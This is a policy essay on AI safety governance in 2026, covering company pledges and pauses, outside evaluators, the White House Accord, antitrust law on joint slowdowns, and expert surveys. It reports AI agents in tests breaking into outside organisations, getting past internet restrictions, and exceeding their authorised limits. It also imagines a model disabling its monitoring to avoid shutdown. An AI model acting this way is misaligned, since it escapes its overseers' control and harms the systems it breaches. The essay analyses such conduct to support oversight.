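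They also worry that small reductions could add up. If five companies acted in sequence and each accepted 5% more risk than the one before, the last would accept about 22% more than the first. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this decline, but its safeguards could still fall almost to the rival's level.

A clause that lets a company loosen its safety commitments in response to a rival's actions could work like the threat of retaliation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only if the rival wants the company to keep those commitments. A rival that only wants to win might not care if the company loosened them, while the public would face more danger.

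In February 2026 Anthropic changed its policy again. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It promised to publish regular risk reports and plans for improving its safeguards.

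Chris Painter of METR, the non-profit evaluator, told TIME that danger could now rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). A pledge to pause also matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue, yet the new policy releases Anthropic from it in that situation. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Still, it announced the change openly, so investors, employees and legislators could take it into account.

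Making such promises legally binding solves only part of the problem, because it gives companies a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its published safety plan, but the developer can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, both it and OpenAI paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

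Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during tests. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. It paused all other tool-based training and testing of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

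These decisions slowed the companies down, so they are better evidence of what the companies care about than promises are. But a company can have several reasons to stop.

The security failures are the most obvious reason OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work, since they mostly stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong. Even a company that cared only about profit would do this, because an agent that escapes from a test could damage its developer's own systems or drive away customers.

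The companies may also have feared lawsuits and investigations, since a second break-in after a clear warning would look worse in court. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Most of the pauses came before that, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation had begun weeks earlier, so the companies may already have known about it.

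Public pressure is harder to separate from the other motives. When the chief executives called for a slowdown that September, some critics thought they were trying to please investors before their companies sold shares, and to prepare for elections in which AI was unpopular, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. But investors could just as easily punish a company for delaying its products, so it isn't clear whether the share sales gave companies more reason to slow down or to keep going.

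If companies acted mainly on principle, we would expect them to be open about their failures, but their records differ. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites until Reuters revealed it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions after the attack on Hugging Face and disclosed three break-ins. It later found and disclosed a fourth, in sessions the first review had missed.

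We would also expect a principled company to hold back before anything went wrong. OpenAI came closest to this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in response to its own tests rather than to harm the model had done. But an agent that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, and OpenAI could expect little sympathy after another accident. The failures probably explain why the companies stopped when they did, but their other motives may have had more influence on how long they stopped and how much they told the public.

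Written policies were a poor guide to what companies did. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause and then paused. It stopped only certain activities, though, while the old pledge had covered development as a whole. The public had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts of what they had stopped.

### Claims that outsiders can check

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues wanted developers to make claims that outsiders could test against evidence. An inspector who can see a developer's records can check whether it used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model, but nobody can disprove its claim that it takes safety seriously. Their recommendations included outside audits, payments to people who find flaws, shared records of accidents, logs of how developers built their systems, and more precise measurement of computing power.

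The most important claims are often the hardest to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report good results on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

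An inspector could verify some promises now. For example, computer logs should show whether Anthropic really waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. To assess whether 14 days is long enough to make the next model safe, an evaluator would need to look beyond the logs at much of what the company sees, and then use judgement.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has begun to allow outside checks. In October 2026 it gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined pieces of information,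 and METR can publicly question a removal without revealing the removed information.

METR has the most generous of the three arrangements that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | Their findings, minus redactions they can challenge | None announced |
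| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own assessors see | Much the same as level 2 | METR |

Companies did not offer these terms at first. NDTV, republishing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and the right to tell readers what it had not seen.

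The companies' fear had some basis. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and tried to reach internal data through an accidentally exposed part of its systems in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator with secrets from several developers would be an especially attractive target.

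An evaluator also needs to be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. It does accept free use of the companies' AI models, as the Associated Press reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and uses them for its own research as well as for evaluations.

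An evaluator can depend on a company for access even when it doesn't depend on it for money. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of four developers, METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that, by METR's own account, any of the companies could have left the process silently, and METR had set itself a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. If a company can end an evaluation whenever it likes, the evaluator has to consider how each criticism will affect the next evaluation. The state-run fund that Anthropic has proposed would change who pays evaluators, but it would remove this pressure only if companies could also no longer choose or dismiss their evaluators.

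Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said they could not audit a frontier developer, and compared them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell's company sells security services, so he has some interest in more auditing, but he is surely right that six people have to leave most of Anthropic's work unexamined.

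Employees can see more than any visiting evaluator, but they can lose their jobs for talking. In October three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to the Los Angeles Times. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, which makes METR's request for private interviews more valuable.

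### METR's report on Anthropic and its redactions

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work was separate from the new embedded team and began earlier, but it is the best example so far of what investigators can achieve with deep access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on one combined measure of capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure came from informal polls and interviews,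 and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

The access let METR correct something Anthropic had told the public. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was accelerating its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

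The public could not see most of the reasons for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, say whether they depended on missing evidence, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

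Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat published in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He wrote that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would expose commercial secrets and show others how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

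This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, since a faster race would endanger everyone. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR saw the redacted evidence and could have told readers if Anthropic had hidden something merely embarrassing, but that helps only readers who trust METR.

METR's record gives readers some reason to trust it. METR (2025) judged that the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report were justified on balance, so it doesn't object to all secrecy. But in May 2026, METR (2026) publicly said that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and that it expected Anthropic to change the public version. An evaluator that only wanted to protect its access would have been unlikely to say so. A second evaluator or a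 regulator with the same access could give readers a further check without exposing the secrets to rivals.

METR's findings also raise the question of whether Anthropic will follow its own policy. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood. Evaluators can say that a company has crossed a threshold, but under a voluntary policy the company still decides whether to agree and what to do next.

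### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). No law requires them to honour the 308-word accord, which commits them to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress. It also calls for an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

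The accord asks for an outside auditor, while in the 2023 commitments the companies promised only to let outsiders test their models. But Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the FTC, told the Associated Press that the accord lacks the specific guidelines on tests and transparency reports that the companies accepted under President Biden. Fewer companies signed the accord, and Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, did not. When reporters asked how the administration would monitor compliance, the White House did not answer directly.

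Myers West said that self-regulation had consistently failed. Wang and colleagues' results suggest a more mixed record, since the average company could document about half of what it had promised. But the commitments produced little public evidence on the security of model weights, the one subject where a failure could not be undone. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" and warned that companies now produce new generations of models within weeks of each other.

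Congress could make the accord binding by writing its terms into a statute, and the FRONTIER Act would do much of this. The administration could act sooner by putting the same terms into its contracts with AI companies. A company that broke them could lose the contract and, if it had lied about complying, might have to repay the government several times over. These penalties would put little pressure on a developer that sold almost nothing to the government.

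The FTC could also use existing law, which forbids companies from misleading consumers. If a developer falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models, the commission could take it to court. It would have a much harder case against a company that had promised only to follow unspecified "safety protocols". The FTC's chairman sits on the president's new Super Intelligence Force, whose job, according to Trump, is to keep the United States dominant in AI, so he might hesitate to bring a case that would slow down an American developer.

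All these methods need more exact terms than the administration has provided so far. The terms would have to state who may audit a company, what the company must show the auditor, how often the auditor reports, what the auditor may publish without the company's approval, and what the company must do after a bad report. Without these details, a company could hire an auditor, show it very little, publish nothing, and still claim to have kept its promise.

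## Sharing information and slowing down together under competition law

Companies could agree among themselves on the details missing from the White House Accord: who audits them, what they report and when they stop. But competitors who agree on how they do business may break competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. The risk depends on what they agree to do. Warning a rival about a hacker is fairly safe, while deciding together to slow down could expose both companies to large damages.

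### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts use two tests. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means a court will not consider the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits and harms to competition.

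Safety may not count as a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on an engineers' association's code of ethics, which stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was bad for the public. An antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this decision arguably stops agencies from accepting any loss of competition in exchange for safety.

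Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company may slow down alone. Two companies may also slow down at the same time if each decides independently. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next one is lawful under Section 1 unless Anthropic arranged it with a rival.

Both customers and the government can sue, and customers who win get three times their losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illegal slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers for six months. They would lose $120 million, and the companies would owe them $360 million. With that much at stake, a cautious company lawyer might forbid even conversations that are probably legal.

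### Four kinds of cooperation

| What companies do together | Safety benefit | Secrets at risk | Danger under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share threats and incidents | Others can look for the same attack or fault | Security weaknesses and embarrassing failures | Low if the information is technical |
| Share safety methods | Careful development becomes cheaper | Research that may also make models more capable | Usually low, but higher if companies stop competing on safety |
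| Agree on standards | Companies can take the same precaution without losing customers to each other | How each company tests its models | Moderate, and higher if the standard shuts out competitors |
| Agree to slow development | Safety work has time to catch up | Capabilities, schedules and computing power | High, because a court may see a limit on output |

In the summer of 2026, one company's disclosure of a security incident helped another find a similar failure. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic then found its own break-ins, which happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

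Sharing safety methods can even make care worthwhile for firms that distrust each other, like those in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. But safety research and capability research overlap, so a developer that shares a test for a dangerous skill may also reveal to its rivals that the skill is achievable.

Companies can also misuse joint safety research. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers over an agreement to develop pollution controls together, alleging that it let them avoid competing to produce better ones. The carmakers settled. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies that do joint research some protection. Those that register a project with the government generally risk paying only actual damages instead of three times as much.

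Standards carry more legal risk when they determine who can do business. If cloud companies agreed to rent computing power only to developers that passed a test written by the largest laboratories, a start-up might be unable to train its models. A standard carries less risk if any company can meet it and each is free to ignore it. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards organisation could deal with AI safety under existing law.

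A standard can also amount to an agreement on pace. If companies all promise to stop training when their models reach a certain capability, they have agreed on when to slow down without naming a date. Holland & Knight warns that a court would see a collective slowdown very differently from joint safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

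Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop common safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum set up a fund for outside safety research, with an initial $10 million.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, such as ways round a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model; and capabilities that might cause large-scale harm. The Forum was mainly concerned with dangers to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

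Members can share all this without discussing prices or release dates, so the agreement stays mostly in the first row of the table. News of a worrying capability is the most sensitive information, because rivals also learn from it how advanced an AI system is. In some models of AI races, knowing who is ahead can make developers less careful.

The agreement binds only companies that sign it. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members when the Forum announced it, and the victim of an AI break-in might not be a developer. Government channels can reach more of these companies, and they are legally safer because a company that reports to an agency is not making a deal with a competitor. According to Lau and colleagues, the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July for cybersecurity problems that AI discovers. A week later, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that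 would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents.

### How joint pacing reached the agenda

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight, he said he was acting then because AI was helping to build its successors, which shortened the time between generations of models, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown that the industry's safeguards were inadequate.

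The incident probably also contributed to OpenAI's training pause in August and its call for mandatory rules in September. OpenAI attributed the call to a jump in capabilities, but the two causes are hard to separate because a more capable agent can do more damage when it escapes.

The first of Amodei's three proposed steps is for companies to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for anyone else. This step needs no agreement between competitors, so it raises little antitrust difficulty.

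Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into computers unaided at a certain rate might have to pass safety tests before its developer continued. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Finally, governments would extend the limits to non-democratic countries, with inspections to check compliance.

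The second step is the one that might break the Sherman Act, as Amodei admitted. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

The same day, Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He also said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that day, according to the lawsuit that followed.

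A few days after the essay appeared, Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable. Bloomberg thought the talks were about cooperating on safety, not about a general slowdown.

### Whether the companies need an exemption

An antitrust exemption is a law that lets competitors do things together that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Lehane said that OpenAI did not need one for its current talks. Amodei's view was that some agreements on pace would need government help. These positions are compatible because the two men were mostly discussing different rows of the table. OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection that quarter, though not necessarily in favour of it.

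Accounts also differ on how broad an exemption the industry wants. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Past and present antitrust officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said on 15 September that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. He suspected that the companies wanted both rules to keep newcomers out and permission to stop competing with each other. Lina Khan, his predecessor under President Biden, said that existing laws dealt with dangerous products and contained no exception for AI.

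Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the department's antitrust division under Biden, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it. He also said AI companies did not have to coordinate to make safe products.

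Kanter's last point is true of a company willing to pay for safety by itself. It is less convincing when a careful company would lose its customers to a careless one, which is why Amodei wants the companies to act together. A law binding every developer would also solve that problem, and it would cover companies that refused to join an agreement. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest while Congress fails to pass such a law.

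Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to a report in The Hill summarised by PYMNTS. The effect would depend on the terms. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller rivals could catch up. But if the leaders wrote a standard that customers or cloud companies then required of everyone, smaller rivals might be unable to afford to comply.

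Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks. The Chamber of Commerce's experts were milder. Most opposed an exemption but wanted the government to explain what companies may do. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not publish a tally of the experts' answers, so the answers are best read as a range of expert opinion.

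In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC told companies worried about antitrust law that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Their statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, not prices, output or business plans. Woodward pointed to this statement as a possible model, and his department was reportedly considering new guidance for AI.

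A company can also describe a planned project to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the project in court. This would suit a limited plan, such as a shared test for dangerous behaviour. It would be less useful for a pacing agreement, because the companies might need to change its terms faster than the department could review them.

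Neither guidance nor a letter would prevent customers or state governments from suing, although a court might find the department's view persuasive. Only Congress can give companies reliable protection from private lawsuits.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. The bill would let companies share information about threats and agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. Bloomberg described it as a narrow exemption for sharing threat information, which leaves out the agreements to delay or limit AI.

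The bill would let companies share information about a listed danger without telling the government. The dangers include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, theft by hostile countries and the loss of human control over AI. Before agreeing on a delay, companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a notice stating the danger and the proposed restriction. They would not need permission, and the bill sets no limit on how long the delay could last.

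The exemption would protect only companies acting for safety. No more than an "insubstantial part" of an agreement could serve another purpose, and the companies would have to prove this if sued. A company that joined a pause partly to protect its lead could lose the exemption. Companies that are always competing would find this test hard to pass, and they could not be sure of passing it until a court decided.

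The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger. Since the bill counts some AI development by hostile countries as a danger, the administration could argue that an American pause would help China. The exemption would therefore be least reliable for the agreements that slowed American developers most. It would have no effect on European Union competition law.

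The notices would be secret. Secrecy would protect commercial plans and details of the danger, but the public might never learn that the companies had agreed to delay a product. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the Justice Department to publish a summary once the danger had passed.

In June, before the Hugging Face incident, Representative Bob Latta offered a similar exemption that also covered delays, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). His version would have given the government more control. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well, and either agency could have ended their immunity if it found that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The Senate bill leaves the FTC out, although Ferguson is one of the exemption's leading critics.

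The Senate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us's *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). A House bill with the same title went to the House Judiciary Committee the same day, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will expire in early January unless Congress passes them.

Supporters had a better chance with the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. The Congressional Record shows only that Schiff and Banks submitted their proposal as an amendment and that the Senate ordered it to "lie on the table". This means the amendment is available for a later vote but is not yet part of the bill. However, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, and Bloomberg's source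 said that the Banks–Schiff proposal had gone into it.

Congressional leaders were still finishing the defence bill in early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would contain new limits on chip sales to China and that the final text could appear within days. Until the text appears, the public cannot tell whether it still includes the antitrust exemption.

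### The lawsuit over Amodei's essay

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they argue that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down and so reduced the value of AI subscriptions. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such an objection would have had little chance of succeeding, because American law generally protects competitors who lobby together.

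Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, as Stan points out. These show that the chief executives shared an opinion, but the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Amodei's remark about a waiver could help either side, because it suggests both that he knew joint pacing might be illegal and that he had not yet agreed to it. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver may be more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what he intended to do without one.

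The plaintiffs must also show that they were harmed. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier would help the companies argue that there was no slowdown, though most of the period METR studied came before the essay.

SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that by 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate its part. The judge ruled only on procedure, not on whether the companies broke the law.

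The Banks–Schiff bill would probably not protect them if they did, because it covers only delays that companies report to the Justice Department in advance. The lawsuit may still influence other companies, since an executive who sees a rival sued over a public essay has a reason to say less about pacing, even when discussing it would be legal.

### What two laboratories could tell each other

Suppose laboratory A finds in testing that its new model sometimes disables its monitoring software when it expects to be shut down. Laboratory B trains its models in a similar way. The table gives the likely legal risk under current law of several things A might do, though a court would look at all the facts.

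| What A does | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Tells B what the model did, what triggered it and how to test for it | Low, because this resembles the technical warnings in the 2014 statement |
| Gives B a training method that reduces the behaviour | Low, if B remains free to use other methods |
| Announces publicly that it will not release the model until it fixes the problem | Low, if A decided this alone and is not inviting rivals to do the same |
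| Privately tells B when it plans to release the model | Serious, because a court could treat the exchange as evidence of an agreement |
| Agrees with B that neither will release a model before 1 March | High, because they have jointly limited what they sell |

After A's warning, B might test its own model, find the same problem and decide to delay its release by two months. A might delay too. Customers would wait longer for both products, but neither company would have promised the other anything, so both could defend their decisions as independent.

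The shared date changes this because each company gives up the freedom to release its model earlier. If A fixed the problem by 1 January, the agreement would keep a safer model off the market for two more months. A would also have less reason to fix the problem quickly, since finishing first would no longer win it any customers. The date could therefore reduce competition to solve the safety problem.

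The companies could instead agree that neither would release a model until it passed a particular test. A could then launch in January, so this agreement would restrict competition less. It would still be riskier than deciding separately, because A and B would have agreed on when they may sell their products.

Companies run the greatest antitrust risk when they share the information that might reassure them most, such as their release plans. As in the stag hunt, B may wait only if it expects A to wait, but A's lawyers will tell A not to discuss its plans with B. An outside evaluator could partly solve this problem by testing both models and publishing whether each had passed, without revealing either company's schedule. A regulator with the legal power to do so could also order both companies to wait, and they would then be obeying the law instead of making a deal.

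## What surveys and joint statements show about consensus

Competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree on a timetable, but their employees can answer a survey, comment on a research agenda or sign a letter to the government. The results so far suggest that experts widely agree on what a careful developer should do, but agree much less on who should enforce this or when the developer should stop.

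### The 2023 survey of experts

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts at AI companies, universities, think tanks and other non-profits what developers should do, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). They rated 50 safety practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85% agreed with a practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Several practices had 98% support, including assessing a model's risks before release, testing it for dangerous capabilities, restricting its use, hiring outside auditors, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make the model misbehave.

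Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) supported outside audits. Even if all 41 experts who did not reply had opposed them, 54% of those invited would still have been in favour. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem than the missing replies. The researchers looked for people with a record in AI safety and governance, and they admit that they probably favoured experts they already knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft as their employer.

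The researchers also took some of the 50 practices from what companies already did or had announced, so company employees were partly rating their own employers' practices. This may help explain why they gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36).

Vague wording probably raised agreement too, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. Two outside reviewers, in the *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, also warned that agreeing with a practice in the abstract is different from carrying it out. For example, respondents gave an average of 1.6 to the statement that companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Two people could both agree with that statement but disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause.

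Support was weaker for telling other people about a model before its release, or letting rivals examine it. The table shows the average ratings.

| Practice before releasing a powerful model | Everyone | Company employees | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let researchers from rival companies examine it | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Notify rival companies | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
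| Notify a government body | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify people it will harm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Company employees seemed more willing to open their models to each other than to notify a government, and academics seemed to prefer the reverse. But the survey included only 25 company employees, 13 academics and 13 people from civil society, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

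The survey is little help on questions of law because every statement described what companies should do, and none covered whether a government should license them. The closest statement, that companies should register large training runs with a government body, had an average score of 1.1. Respondents were more divided on open models than on most subjects. About 14% disagreed that companies should have to show a powerful model is safe enough before open-sourcing it.

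While the survey was still open, 21 of the invited experts met online to discuss what stood in the way of good practice. They mentioned races between companies, antitrust law, and the fear that risks a company disclosed would be used as evidence against it in court. They also stressed the need for a way to enforce whatever practices emerged.

### What later surveys add

Later surveys had different questions and respondents, so they cannot show whether support for the 50 practices has grown. They are more useful for learning what people outside the AI safety field think.

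For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who work on national security. There were 111 respondents, according to Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Most respondents thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was already at or above the highest level they personally found acceptable. They agreed that the government lacks its own capacity to test AI systems, but disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered.

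Respondents also worried that officials depend on the industry for expertise. One, quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, feared that companies could use this dependence "to shape policy in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey and helped launch it. The answers may still be right, but a similar result from a neutral sponsor would be more convincing.

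The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that more than 80% expected fragmented AI governance, and only 5% thought that domestic regulators and courts would keep up. More than 70% named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. These are forecasts, so they don't show which rules the experts would support.

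The same experts split almost evenly over who will be able to build the most capable AI. Forty-six per cent expected this ability to stay with a few developers, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. An agreement among five companies would achieve much less if fifty other developers could build the same models.

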